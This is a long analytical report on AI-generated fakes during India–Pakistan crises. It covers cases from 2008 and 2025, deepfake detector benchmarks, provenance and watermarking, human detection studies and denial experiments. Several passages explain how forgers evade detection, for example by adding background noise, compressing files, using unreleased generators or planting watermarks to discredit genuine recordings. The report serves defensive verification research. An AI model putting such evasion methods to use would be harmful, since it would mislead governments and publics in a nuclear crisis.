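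The total number of people who saw the clip is unknown. Hogan reports that thousands of Indian accounts shared it and that it reached mainstream television debates before anyone exposed it. It also spread on WhatsApp, where outsiders cannot count views. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, notes that viral posts can have a median engagement half-life of under two hours. If engagement halves every two hours, only about one per cent of a post's audience is still to come after 13 hours. Reposts bring in new viewers, so the real figure is higher, but most people who saw the clip on X probably did so before BOOM published.

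Exposing the recording as fake did not settle whether Pakistan had lost the jets. Chatterjee said that reports of the losses were unverified and that nobody had officially confirmed them. Similarly, India could determine that a recorded order to raise a nuclear alert was synthetic and still not know whether Pakistan had raised its alert.

The Indian government was slow to admit its own losses. Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025) reports that during the fighting the government blocked the news site The Wire for about a day, until the site agreed to remove an article on Pakistan's claim to have shot down a French-made Indian fighter. On 31 May General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, acknowledged for the first time that India had lost jets. Once an official has made a real admission, it is easier to fake a bigger one, and a forger later altered footage of Chauhan so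 that he seemed to admit losing four Rafales. People shared the video as a statement by the army chief, a mix-up that Dawn's *Viral video does not show Indian Army chief* (2025) traces.

### The commander's nuclear alert

The clip of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert would matter most to a nuclear rival, but it is much harder to trace. Mirza's July 2025 article in Modern Diplomacy seems to be the earliest mention of it. She refers to audio messages, in the plural, but does not name the commander, the accounts that posted the messages or any broadcaster that used them, or give an audience figure.

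Beaty mentions the recording in half a sentence that September. He lists AI-made satellite images, fabricated strike footage and the commander's audio in the same order as Mirza, so he may have relied on her article. He implies that somebody debunked the posts but does not say who. Khan, Raj and Khan describe the AI-made items they found in some detail, including a picture of Narendra Modi directing Pakistan's army chief to sign the ceasefire, but the recording isn't among them. Fact-checkers in both countries were looking for such material, yet none seems to have published a check of the recording.

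The recording may have circulated only in private WhatsApp groups. The story could also be a garbled version of Pakistan's conflicting statements that day about a meeting of the National Command Authority. Nukta's *Year after Pakistan India war* recalls that speculation about a nuclear confrontation spread rapidly after those statements. On this evidence the recording should not count as a documented case, because nobody can establish when it circulated or identify a correction whose speed could be measured.

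Had there been a fake audio recording of a commander giving an order, the methods that exposed the Chaudhry clip would mostly have failed. An audio file shows no journalists whom fact-checkers could match to an older video. The lack of a television broadcast would prove nothing either, because a commander would not give such an order on television. Fact-checkers would have had only voice-analysis software and the opinions of people who knew the commander.

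### The radiation letter

A forged letter about a nuclear accident is better documented. During the fighting, rumours spread that India had struck a nuclear site in the Kirana Hills, near Pakistan's Sargodha airbase. On 12 May, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti of the Indian Air Force told reporters that India had not hit the hills. Around midnight that night, several large Indian accounts on X published almost identical posts about a "medical emergency" in Pakistan, illustrated with hospital photographs from the Covid pandemic. One of them also circulated the forged letter, which appeared to confirm a radiation leak.

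The letter, titled "Radiological Safety Bulletin" and dated 13 May, seemed to come from Pakistan's climate ministry. The Indian site OpIndia ran an article on the speculation but conceded that the letter might well be fake. Alt News had exposed it by 7:53 p.m. Indian time on 13 May, when Radio Free's *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* (2025) reposted its findings, about 20 hours after the midnight posts. Hussain's *Fake document claims radiation leak in Pakistan after India conflict* (2025), a Pakistani fact-check, followed on 14 May.

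The letter was a careless forgery. According to Soch Fact Check, its issuing agency does not exist, its email address has a misplaced full stop, and the crescent and star on its emblem are wrong. Soch Fact Check thought the errors looked like those of an AI image generator. Later that week the International Atomic Energy Agency, the only neutral body with the standing to make such a statement, said that it knew of no radiation release from any Pakistani nuclear facility.

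The letter was forged and there was no leak, but India had apparently struck the hills after all, with the stray drone that Chauhan disclosed more than a year later. Bharti may not have known about the drone when he spoke. His statement shows the risk of drafting a denial in a hurry. India could truthfully have said that the letter was false, and it would have done better to deny only what it had checked. Published accounts of the DGMOs' calls that week do not mention the letter.

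### What two studies counted

Khan, Raj and Khan collected 1,200 posts from several platforms for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a think tank in Washington. They used keywords and hashtags from the reports of fact-checkers such as BOOM and BBC Verify, and added Hindi and Urdu versions. Of the 437 posts they examined on X, 179 (41 per cent) came from verified accounts, and only 73 (17 per cent) carried a Community Note, a correction that X's users can attach to a post.

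Dad's Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) published a second study, *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, in August 2026. Khan, Khan and colleagues gathered material dating from May to December 2025 on six platforms and coded about 1,100 posts, 275 of them on X. Most came from Indian accounts. All the X posts they had recorded from April and May 2025 were still online when the study came out, whereas Meta and TikTok had removed many of theirs.

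Neither team published what share of the false posts was made with AI, or what share was old or mislabelled footage, although both sorted their posts into such categories. Khan and colleagues at CSOH report only that recycled footage was the most common technique on both sides.

Their examples suggest that AI-made items were rarer but could spread further. An AI-generated picture of Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in ruins had 9.6 million views and no Community Note. Three video game clips passed off as air combat had between 1.3 and 2.2 million views each. Footage of bombing in Gaza, relabelled as an Indian strike, had 727,000. Because the authors chose these examples, the view counts are a poor basis for averages.

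The CSOH sample is likely to over-represent fakes that fact-checkers had already noticed, because the search began with their reports. The DRF sample mixes falsehoods with hate speech, so its total is not a count of fakes. The two samples are not independent, because CSOH supplied DRF's Indian data, which may partly explain the predominance of Indian accounts. Khan and colleagues at DRF looked mainly at English and Urdu posts, could not see inside private messaging groups, and did not try to measure how common disinformation was or whether it changed anyone's opinion. Neither study measured the time between a fake and its correction.

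Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, recalled examining about 70 different false posts by the end of 7 May, the first day. He told the Reuters Institute that most fakes began on X and then moved to television, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Pratik Sinha of Alt News saw corrections take the same path. BOOM's editors had a procedure for publishing partial findings before the full story was ready. A government could do the same when denying a fake, provided it kept to what it knew.

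### Denials for a home audience

Both governments issued rebuttals, but aimed them at their own citizens. India's government fact-checking unit, PIB Fact Check, posted many on X. One rejected a claim that Pakistan had shot down a Sukhoi jet and captured its pilot. Another, about old rocket footage, opened with "Pakistan Propaganda Alert!", so a Pakistani officer reading it would learn what India wanted Indians to think.

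The Indian government also made it harder for Pakistani corrections to reach Indian readers. In April it blocked 17 Pakistani YouTube channels, including Dawn's, and some official Pakistani accounts on X. During the fighting it ordered X to block about 8,000 more accounts. Indian fact-checkers still exposed the Chaudhry clip, even though it favored India.

Ministers in both countries shared false reports. Several Indian outlets used a picture of a 2023 naval drill to report an attack on Karachi's port, and Kiren Rijiju, a minister in Modi's cabinet, shared one of the posts. Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister, shared a fabricated article in which the *Daily Telegraph* called Pakistan's air force the king of the skies. The *Telegraph* found no such headline in its archive, according to Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online*. Both men shared good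 news about their own forces, perhaps the kind of claim ministers are least likely to check. Neither case shows how they would have treated an alarming recording of the enemy.

In *A Live-Streamed Crisis*, Ruhee Neog, who directs a security institute in Delhi, recounts asking herself how she could know what was real. She relied on official Indian briefings and closely followed Pakistani statements. She thinks governments are bound to authenticate recordings too slowly, because officials must follow procedures while a clip is already spreading.

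Some fakes impersonated the leader of a third country. While India and Pakistan were fighting, people shared a clip, forged from a 2016 speech, of Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" (AAP FactCheck's *Trump did not threaten Pakistan during NY speech*). Another fake used footage from 2020 to show Trump accusing India of breaking the ceasefire and warning of a nuclear conflict that could draw in Russia, according to Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake*. American officials were in touch with both governments at the time, so a false American threat could have confused either. A denial agreed between Delhi and Islamabad would not have helped, because only Washington could confirm what the president had said.

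The forgeries continued after the ceasefire. BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* reports that the outlet had published more than 30 fact-checks of synthetic media connected with the rivalry by early December 2025, or about one a week. India's service chiefs were regular targets, partly because they now appeared on television more often, which gave forgers more footage to copy. A channel between the two governments would be useless if officials reported every such clip on it, so they would need to reserve it for recordings that could change the other side's view of an attack or an alert.

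### A threatening call in November 2008

On the night of 28 November 2008, while Indian commandos were still fighting gunmen in Mumbai, a hoax caller fooled Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, without using AI. The caller claimed to be Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved at once against the people behind the attack.

The newspaper *Dawn* disclosed the call on 6 December. By its account, Zardari's staff had skipped some of the usual checks because of the tension. Pakistan put its air force on its highest alert, and the alarm lasted nearly 24 hours. It ended after the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, telephoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night and he told her he had made no such call. The caller had reportedly also tried to reach Rice but failed to get past her staff. A year later *Dawn* identified him as Omar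 Saeed Sheikh, a militant who had used a smuggled mobile phone in a Pakistani prison, where he was being held for his part in the kidnapping of the journalist Daniel Pearl.

Pakistan's government disputed part of this. Its information minister said that staff had verified the call and that caller ID had shown an Indian foreign ministry number. However, callers can falsify caller ID. Mukherjee complained that Pakistan was using the story to divert attention from Mumbai.

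Pakistan could have settled the question much sooner, because its foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, was in Delhi that night and could have asked Mukherjee directly. Islamabad sent a plane to bring him home. No account of that night mentions a call on the foreign secretaries' hotline. The denial that ended the alarm came through Washington, which was slower than a call to Delhi but meant Pakistan didn't have to take India's word for it.

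### False mayors and a false secretary of state

In June 2022 several European mayors held video calls with a man who looked and sounded like Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Franziska Giffey, the mayor of Berlin, talked to him for about half an hour. She became suspicious when he complained of Ukrainian refugees cheating the German benefits system, asked her to send young men home to fight, and then asked for advice on holding a gay pride event. The call broke off, and her office checked with Ukraine's ambassador, who confirmed that the call was fake. José Luis Martínez-Almeida, the mayor of Madrid, ended his call early and went to the police. Michael Ludwig, the mayor of Vienna, noticed nothing wrong and announced the conversation on social media.

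Giffey's office blamed a deepfake, but journalists at the German broadcaster ARD matched the images to an interview Klitschko had given that spring. The callers had probably re-edited genuine video while someone spoke over it. The Russian comedians Vovan and Lexus, who specialise in hoax calls to politicians, said they were responsible. The method hardly mattered to the mayors, since the caller's strange requests were what made Giffey doubt him.

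In mid-June 2025 someone impersonating Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, opened an account on the messaging app Signal with a display name that resembled his government email address. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, and left at least two of them voicemails in an AI-generated imitation of Rubio's voice. The State Department warned its diplomats in a cable of 3 July, and an American official described the attempts as unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. The department did not publicly explain who had noticed the fraud or how.

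During the May 2025 fighting, an account using the name and photograph of an Indian naval officer, Abhilash Tomy, spread false stories, according to Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025). A displayed name, like the number displayed in Islamabad, is weak evidence of who sent a message.

Giffey was helped by the absurdity of what her caller wanted. The 2008 caller said what a frightened Pakistani official already expected an Indian minister to say. An impostor who threatens war during a nuclear crisis will sound plausible for the same reason, so the official who takes the call cannot count on noticing anything odd and has to check every time, as Berlin did with the ambassador.

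### A surrender that Ukraine expected

On 2 March 2022, a week into Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian government's strategic communications centre warned the public that Russia might release a fabricated video of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. On 16 March, hackers put such a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 and ran its message across the channel's live broadcast. Zelensky dismissed it as a childish provocation in a video of his own the same day, and Meta removed the fake from its platforms.

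The Zelensky fake was poor, with a head that did not fit the body, so the warning was not the only reason it failed. Zelensky was also speaking to Ukrainians who wanted to hear that he was still fighting. A Pakistani general who appeared on television to deny a nuclear alert could respond just as quickly, but his most important viewers would be Indian officers with good reason to distrust him. Advance warning might still help rivals. If two governments had told each other in peacetime that they expected forgeries of named commanders, an officer who then heard one would at least have considered that it might be fake.

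In a smaller case, from the Iran war of 2025–26, an AI-made video showed Trump advising Pakistan to stay out of the conflict. It had 77,900 views on X when journalists checked it, according to Geo Fact Check's *Video claiming to show Trump warning Pakistan over US-Iran tensions*. They traced the images to a press conference that Trump held with Elon Musk on 30 May 2025. Like the Chaudhry clip, the video added a new voice to footage of a genuine press conference, and a search for the original images exposed it. Such searches will stop working when forgers generate the whole scene.

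### Did any fake change a decision?

Only the 2008 call was closely followed by a documented military response, and it is uncertain whether the call caused it. Pakistan had reasons to fear an attack that weekend even without the call, since India was already blaming Pakistani militants for the Mumbai attacks. Zardari's government also benefited from the story, because a frightened US government was more likely to restrain India. Still, *Dawn* described the alert as a reaction to the call, and the timing supports that. The 2008 call is the best evidence in these cases that an impostor can prompt a military response from a nuclear-armed state.

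The evidence for May 2025 is weaker, and analysts disagree about the crisis. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, a Swedish think tank, concluded soon afterwards that disinformation and strikes on nuclear-related military sites had nearly caused a nuclear crisis, according to ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025). A later paper from the institute argued that the fighting could have "easily spiralled", according to The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak N-clash* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, judged that leaders on both sides had managed escalation "rather adeptly" after the initial violence.

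These judgements are compatible, since leaders can handle a dangerous situation well. But the institute's 2025 warning groups disinformation with strikes on military sites, and the strikes alone would explain most of the danger. Neither think tank identifies a decision that an Indian or Pakistani leader made because of a fake.

Evidence of that kind would have to come from inside the two governments. Officials misled by a fake would have good reason to keep quiet, and those who ignored one might never have written it down. Researchers know what Johnson and Kosygin told each other in June 1967 largely because the State Department published their messages decades later. India and Pakistan have published nothing comparable about May 2025.

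## Experiments: how well fakes can be identified and how people respond to denials

Technicians from two rival states probably could not agree within hours that a clip was fake if they had only the file and detection software. Even good detectors miss many recent fakes and label some genuine recordings as fake, and different detectors often disagree about the same file. The technicians would agree faster if they found the original footage, as fact-checkers did with the fake Chaudhry briefing of May 2025, but a cloned voice or a fully generated video has no original to find.

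### How a detector works

Engineers usually build a detector by training a neural network on many thousands of files known to be genuine or fake until it gives the fakes higher scores. The network learns to respond to traces that people rarely notice, such as the regular patterns some generators leave when they enlarge a small internal picture to full size. The detector gives each new file a score between 0 and 1 and flags it as fake if the score is above a threshold chosen by the user, often 0.5.

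A detector can flag a genuine recording (a false positive) or fail to flag a fake (a miss). Raising the threshold for flagging reduces false positives but increases misses. Both errors could be dangerous in a nuclear crisis. A false positive could lead a government to dismiss real evidence that its rival had raised its alert level, and a miss would make a forged order more credible.

Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the score threshold for labelling a file fake. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine file, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

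A detector with a respectable AUC can still be of little use to an official who has to avoid false positives. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a detector from their own company, BitMind, on 814 videos that had circulated online in 2024. Its AUC was 0.82, slightly better than that of the best commercial product in an earlier test on the same collection. At the usual threshold, it caught 58 per cent of the fakes and flagged 14 per cent of the genuine videos. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 1 per cent of the genuine videos, the detector caught 24 per cent of the fakes.

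A detector's score is also not a probability. Miyachi and Uys found that their image detector was badly overconfident on a large set of degraded pictures, so the 99 per cent rating one detector gave the Chaudhry audio does not mean a one-in-a-hundred chance of error.

### Fakes that people met online

The 814 videos come from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of material from social media and a free checking site that journalists used. It holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, all flagged in 2024 as possibly fake. The best commercial detectors correctly judged 78 per cent of the videos, 89 per cent of the audio and 82 per cent of the images. Free detectors did much worse, with AUCs 45 to 50 per cent below their scores on older academic test sets. The commercial detectors' audio score is probably too high, because the team sometimes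 consulted commercial detectors when deciding which clips were fake.

Newer generators have made detection harder. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (*DF26*, 2026) collected 271 genuine five-second clips, each showing one person speaking at a podium, in a studio or to a webcam, and used seven recent video generators to produce 2,420 imitations. They ran nine published detectors on the clips without sound. The best had an AUC of 0.70, and most were close to 0.5, which is no better than chance. One detector that had an AUC of 0.94 on an earlier test set fell to 0.50. On clips from Google's Veo 3.1, eight of the nine scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real clips.

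All nine detectors had been trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, and Shykula and colleagues attribute much of the failure to that. When they retrained the best detector on clips from a single recent generator, its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators, none of which it had been trained on. But retraining it on a different generator left its average score almost unchanged, and a third generator made it worse. The engineers could not have known in advance which training set would help.

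Frequent retraining works against generators that engineers can obtain. On video from recent generators, BitMind's November 2025 version had an AUC of 0.86, and its April 2026 version, which had trained on those generators' output, reached 0.94. An intelligence agency that built its own generator would keep it secret, so no company could train on its output before a crisis. A detector would then perform more like the November version, or worse if the generator worked unusually. Among 21 image generators, BitMind's detector was nearly perfect on 18, but its AUC fell to 0.86 on one that draws pixels directly and skips the enlarging step.

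Social media platforms also make fakes harder to detect, because they compress files and discard the fine detail that holds many of the traces. BitMind's image detector had an AUC of 0.94 on original pictures, 0.86 on compressed ones and 0.80 on shrunken ones. *LITE* (2026) also reports a marked drop in detection performance after social-media compression. A recording forwarded through several WhatsApp groups is therefore a poor copy to test. An intelligence service might hold a cleaner copy but would be reluctant to show it to the rival, since that could reveal how it was listening.

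Users also edit the videos they post. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, gathered clips from five platforms, including TikTok and YouTube, and found that a detector with 99 per cent accuracy on laboratory material was 69 per cent accurate on these clips. They also tested common edits one at a time. Adding comments that scroll across the screen cut one detector's accuracy from 85 to 45 per cent. Heavy skin smoothing, a popular beauty filter, raised the share of genuine faces that another detector labelled fake from 27 to 39 per cent.

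Detection tools also struggle with political material. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a test on political fakes from social media, found that a few commercial tools did well on images, but several tools that were reasonable on images did much worse on video. During the 2026 war with Iran, NewsGuard found that detection tools made mistakes on images from the fighting. The head of AI or Not, a detection company that claims 98.9 per cent accuracy on its website, told NewsGuard that poor image quality can sometimes cause false positives.

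### Hindi, Urdu and noisy audio

A leaked order from a Pakistani commander would probably be audio in Urdu, with some English mixed in, and there is little evidence on how well fakes of that kind can be identified. *UrduSpeech* (2026) reports that resources for detecting Urdu deepfakes remain scarce and that Urdu sounds close to Hindi. *Hindi audio-video-Deepfake (HAV-DF)* (2024) describes one of the few Urdu collections, which started from only 495 sentences taken from news sources.

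The closest evidence comes from tests on Hindi. *SpeechFake* (2025) trained two detectors on English and Chinese speech and tested them in 46 languages. Both made very few errors in English and Chinese but did noticeably worse in other languages, particularly French and Hindi, even though their training had included every forgery method in the test. Longer training closed most of the gap for the detector built on a model trained on many languages, but not for the other.

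Other tests also found that detectors do worse on unfamiliar recordings. Six detectors in *XMAD-Bench* (2025) judged 92 to nearly 100 per cent of familiar recordings correctly, but only 73 to 89 per cent when the sources and languages were new. *HQ-MPSD* (2025) tested detectors on recordings in which only part of the speech had been replaced, as someone might do to change a single word in a genuine order. The best system had an error rate of 0.29 per cent in English, at the threshold where the rates of false positives and misses are equal. Every system did considerably worse in seven languages it had not been trained on.

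Background sound affects detection about as much as language does. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), noise raised a detector's error rate from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent, and training on noisy recordings lowered it to 2.55 per cent. Chandra and colleagues found that background music cut accuracy by about 18 percentage points and made detectors miss many more fakes. A forger can easily add music or radio static, and static would also make a supposed military intercept more convincing.

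### Two teams checking the same file

In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 detectors on the same 100 images, 79 of them fake and 21 genuine. The best, a commercial product, caught 77 of the 78 fakes it judged but also flagged three genuine images. Another commercial product flagged no genuine images but caught only 24 fakes. One free detector caught every fake but also flagged 19 of the 21 genuine images. It still had an accuracy of 81 per cent because most of the images were fake, and labelling all of them fake would have scored 79 per cent.

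The set is small, and Deshmukh and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. But an Indian team using the cautious product and a Pakistani team using the free detector would have contradicted each other on most of the images, even if both had reported their results honestly.

The two governments would have many detectors to choose from. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper from one of the vendors, reports that an October 2026 leaderboard listed 28 audio detectors. Eleven can be downloaded, which matters because neither army would send an intercepted recording to a foreign company. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) describes a shared test set of more than 50,000 items from a wide range of generators, which Microsoft and its partners last updated in spring 2026. Rivals could start from such a set if they wanted to agree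 on a detector in peacetime, as the superpowers agreed on instruments before measuring each other's nuclear explosions.

Trained people agree with each other more often than software does. Chandra's team had a senior labeller recheck a tenth of the collection, who disagreed with the original label on 6.6 per cent of the videos, 7.9 per cent of the audio and 9 per cent of the images. In most of these cases one of the two had answered "unknown". One labeller said real and the other fake for 2.1 per cent of the videos, 0.6 per cent of the audio and none of the images.

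Those figures are the most encouraging for a joint check, but they come from colleagues who followed the same written procedure and could search the web for the original source. Rival officials would have a motive to disagree and could avoid a verdict by answering "unknown".

Analysis of real cases is often inconclusive. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, runs a group of forensic experts who analyse suspicious media for journalists and fact-checkers. In 36 per cent of the cases it studied, some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result, because of heavy compression or a lack of suitable training data, among other reasons. The group's 2025 cases included material from the Iran–Israel war. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (2025) reports that long, realistic videos were outpacing detection.

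### What a flag is worth

Suppose an office collects 1,000 clips during a crisis, 20 of them fake, and runs a detector that misjudges 5 per cent of fakes and 5 per cent of genuine clips. The detector flags 19 of the 20 fakes and 49 of the 980 genuine clips, so only 28 per cent of the 68 flagged clips are fake. Most of the flags are wrong because genuine clips far outnumber fakes.

The unflagged clips are much less likely to be fake, since only one of the 932 is. A detector with this error rate is therefore useful for screening out most of the genuine clips, but a flag is weak evidence that any single clip is fake.

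For one disputed recording, the answer depends on how likely the listener thought a fake was beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the recording is fake:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of fakes flagged ÷ share of genuine clips flagged)

If a detector has a 5 per cent error rate on both real and fake recordings, a flag multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. Suppose Indian officers have other reasons to expect a Pakistani nuclear alert, and give only a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a recording of one is fake. A flag raises those odds to 19 to 9, or a 68 per cent chance. That leaves almost one chance in three that the alert is real, and no commander would stand down at that level of risk. Pakistani officers who know that nobody gave the order would consider the same flag conclusive.

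At the strict threshold, a flag from the BitMind video detector multiplies the odds that a video is fake by a larger factor, about 24, so it would be strong evidence. But the detector misses three fakes in four, so the lack of a flag would only lower a 50 per cent probability of fakery to about 44 per cent. A government that wanted to insist that a fake was genuine could still cite that result.

Running several detectors helps less than it seems to. If two detectors with 5 per cent error rates made unrelated mistakes, a flag from both would multiply the odds that a file is fake by 361. But detectors trained on the same collection tend to fail on the same files, as most of the nine did with Veo.

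### Provenance records and watermarks

With provenance records, technicians don't have to look for traces of forgery. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records are known to the public as Content Credentials. When a camera or editing program saves a file, it calculates a short fingerprint of the contents, then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint and details such as the device and later edits. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the file afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches.

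A valid record proves that the holder of a certain key signed this exact file, but not that the scene was real, because a camera will sign even a photograph of a screen. A rival would also ask who controls the key, since an army can sign a false recording of itself as easily as a true one.

The record is easy to lose because it is extra data attached to the file, and many websites and messaging apps discard such data when they compress an upload. It is also lost when someone takes a screenshot or uses a second phone to record the first one's loudspeaker. Most genuine recordings never had a record. A missing record therefore does not show whether a clip came from an old phone, was forwarded or is a forgery.

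A watermark is a faint signal that the generator hides in the picture or sound itself. Google's SynthID is the best-known example. Finding the signal shows that a generator with that watermark made or altered the file, and the signal can survive some editing that would strip out a provenance record. Heavy processing may still destroy it, and a forger can use a generator that never adds one. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine leaked recording could also run a copy through an AI editing tool that adds the signal, circulate the marked copy, and claim that the leak had been AI-made all along.

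Neither method covered much of what people saw in 2026. In July, Deshmukh and colleagues wrote that both depended on voluntary adoption and gave no protection against the enormous amount of unmarked material in circulation. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* had described much the same problems of adoption and resilience with marking content. Shykula and colleagues obtained clips with no visible watermark from all four of their commercial generators, though the clips may have had invisible ones. Their other three generators were open-source, and anyone who runs such software on their own computer can usually leave the watermark out.

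Signing would help most with public statements. If Pakistan's military had signed every genuine briefing, an editor in Delhi could have noticed within seconds that the Chaudhry clip had no signature. Signing would not help verify a leaked nuclear order. Armies don't sign secret orders so that an enemy can check them, so a recording of one would lack a signature whether or not it was genuine.

### Human eyes and ears

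*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People judged 55.5 per cent of items correctly (margin of error 48.9 to 62.1), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did best on audio, at 62 per cent, followed by video at 57 and images at 53, but the audio figure rests on only eight results and has a very wide margin of error. Training with feedback, help from AI and exaggerating a fake's flaws raised accuracy to about 65 per cent.

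A later meta-analysis of still faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), had a very similar result. It combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found 56.1 per cent accuracy, or 62.2 per cent in experiments that tried to improve it. People were better at recognising real faces than fake ones. Some of the research reviewed in *Is this real?* also found that people were overconfident.

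Shykula and colleagues tested about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, on the same muted clips they gave their detectors. The volunteers recognised 52.6 per cent of the fakes and 76 per cent of the genuine clips. They caught only a quarter of the clips from one generator that started from the first frame of a real video. They called genuine clips fake about as often, so they could not tell these fakes from real footage. Several detectors did fairly well on that generator, with AUCs of about 0.8. People and software fail on different clips, which is a good reason to use both.

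Groups of people identify fakes much better than individuals. In *Warning*, a study of synthetic speech, listeners misjudged about a quarter of the clips. Averaging many listeners' judgements of each clip raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.96, close to that of detectors trained on similar material. Detectors without such training scored only 0.25 and often classified genuine speech as fake. Giving listeners examples of deepfakes beforehand hardly helped.

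Two governments could copy the averaging with little effort by having a few dozen officers from each side judge a recording separately before discussing it. However, voice clones have improved since the study, and averaging removes only the mistakes that listeners make independently, so it would not correct for a fear that all the officers on one side shared.

### Experiments on false denials

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested Chesney and Citron's prediction of a liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician from either text or video, then saw a response that the researchers had made up for the politician. In some versions, the politician falsely called the story misinformation, either by suggesting that nobody could know what was true or by rallying supporters against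 the other side. In others, the politician apologised or said nothing. The researchers then measured support for the politician.

Politicians' false claims of misinformation raised their support among voters of different parties. Williamson's summary for policymakers, *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, reports that lying worked better than apologising or staying silent. The claims worked against text reports but were largely ineffective against video, and they did not lower people's general trust in the media. In another experiment, fact-checking could wipe out the politician's gain.

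So the liar's dividend was real for text, but people still mostly believed video. An honest government would presumably also struggle to convince people that a fake video was fake, because the participants heard the same words that an innocent politician would have used and had only the evidence to go on. A truthful denial of a forged letter, like the one about a radiation leak in May 2025, should be more convincing. Schiff and colleagues did not test audio on its own, which is the form a leaked order would most likely take.

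Trust in video may not last. Shykula's volunteers called 24 per cent of genuine clips fake, but they knew they were looking for fakes, and half of their clips were fake. If ordinary viewers became as suspicious, they would be more likely to believe denials that a video is genuine, whether or not the denials were true.

The fact-checking result suggests that corrections work better when they come from someone other than the accused, but independent sources are hard to find in a war. Most voters can turn to a newspaper that neither candidate controls, whereas Indian and Pakistani viewers in May 2025 relied largely on outlets from their own side. Indian fact-checkers, such as those who corrected the Chaudhry clip, were the most likely to persuade an Indian audience.

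Few experiments have tested how fakes affect people, as opposed to whether people can spot them. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, searched 2,004 papers for experiments on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour and found 22. They complain that grave warnings about deepfakes are rarely supported by such evidence. Cantrell's doctoral thesis on disinformation in foreign policy proposes that a state could use disinformation to divide a rival's public, which would make it harder for the rival's government to make promises that others believe. One of the thesis's two survey experiments tests the first step, the effect of false political information on people who merely come across it. A fake could cause trouble in this way even if no leader believed it.

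### From volunteers to leaders

The results of the detection experiments probably apply fairly well to officials, since generals don't hear better than students and nothing suggests that rank helps anyone spot a generated face. Officials do have the advantage of other help, such as analysts, satellite pictures and colleagues who have met the speaker.

The experiments on denial apply much less well to nuclear rivals. Schiff and colleagues measured whether voters, many of whom already wanted to like a politician, went on supporting him. An Indian prime minister has no such goodwill towards a Pakistani general. He would be deciding whether to believe the denial, and a mistake could lead to the destruction of a city. Analysts would press him to ask for proof, so a bare denial might sway him less than it swayed the voters. But a leader who badly wants to avoid war might accept a weak denial.

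A war game would come closer to a real crisis. Retired officers and diplomats could play the Indian leadership and hear a recording of a Pakistani commander ordering an alert. Some teams would hear Pakistan deny it on television, others would get the denial over the DGMO hotline, and others would also be offered a garrison inspection. The organisers would record how many teams raised their own alert level. Half the teams should get a genuine recording, because a procedure that calms everyone down is dangerous if the alert is real.

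Such a game would have to be large. If 50 per cent of teams raised their alert after a television denial and 30 per cent after a hotline call, the organisers would need about 93 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. With five players a team, comparing two kinds of denial would take more than 900 people, and few countries have that many retired officials who have handled a nuclear crisis. Organisers could fill the teams with students, but the results would again depend on how well volunteers stand in for leaders.

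## Surveys and expert proposals for AI confidence-building measures

Diplomats from many countries have rated confidence-building measures for AI, but they were not asked about faked recordings. At the end of May 2024, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) invited delegates from all the UN's regional groups to a closed workshop, where they rated ten measures. Six of these came in two versions, making sixteen options in total. The delegates scored each option from 1 to 4 for political acceptability, and again for how much good it would do. Puscas, who wrote up the results, did not give the number of states that voted and cautioned that a larger group might have answered differently.

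The scores below include the highest and lowest, and those that bear most closely on fakes.

| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitment to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Track II exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agreed principles for high-risk uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
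| New international body for exchanges on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
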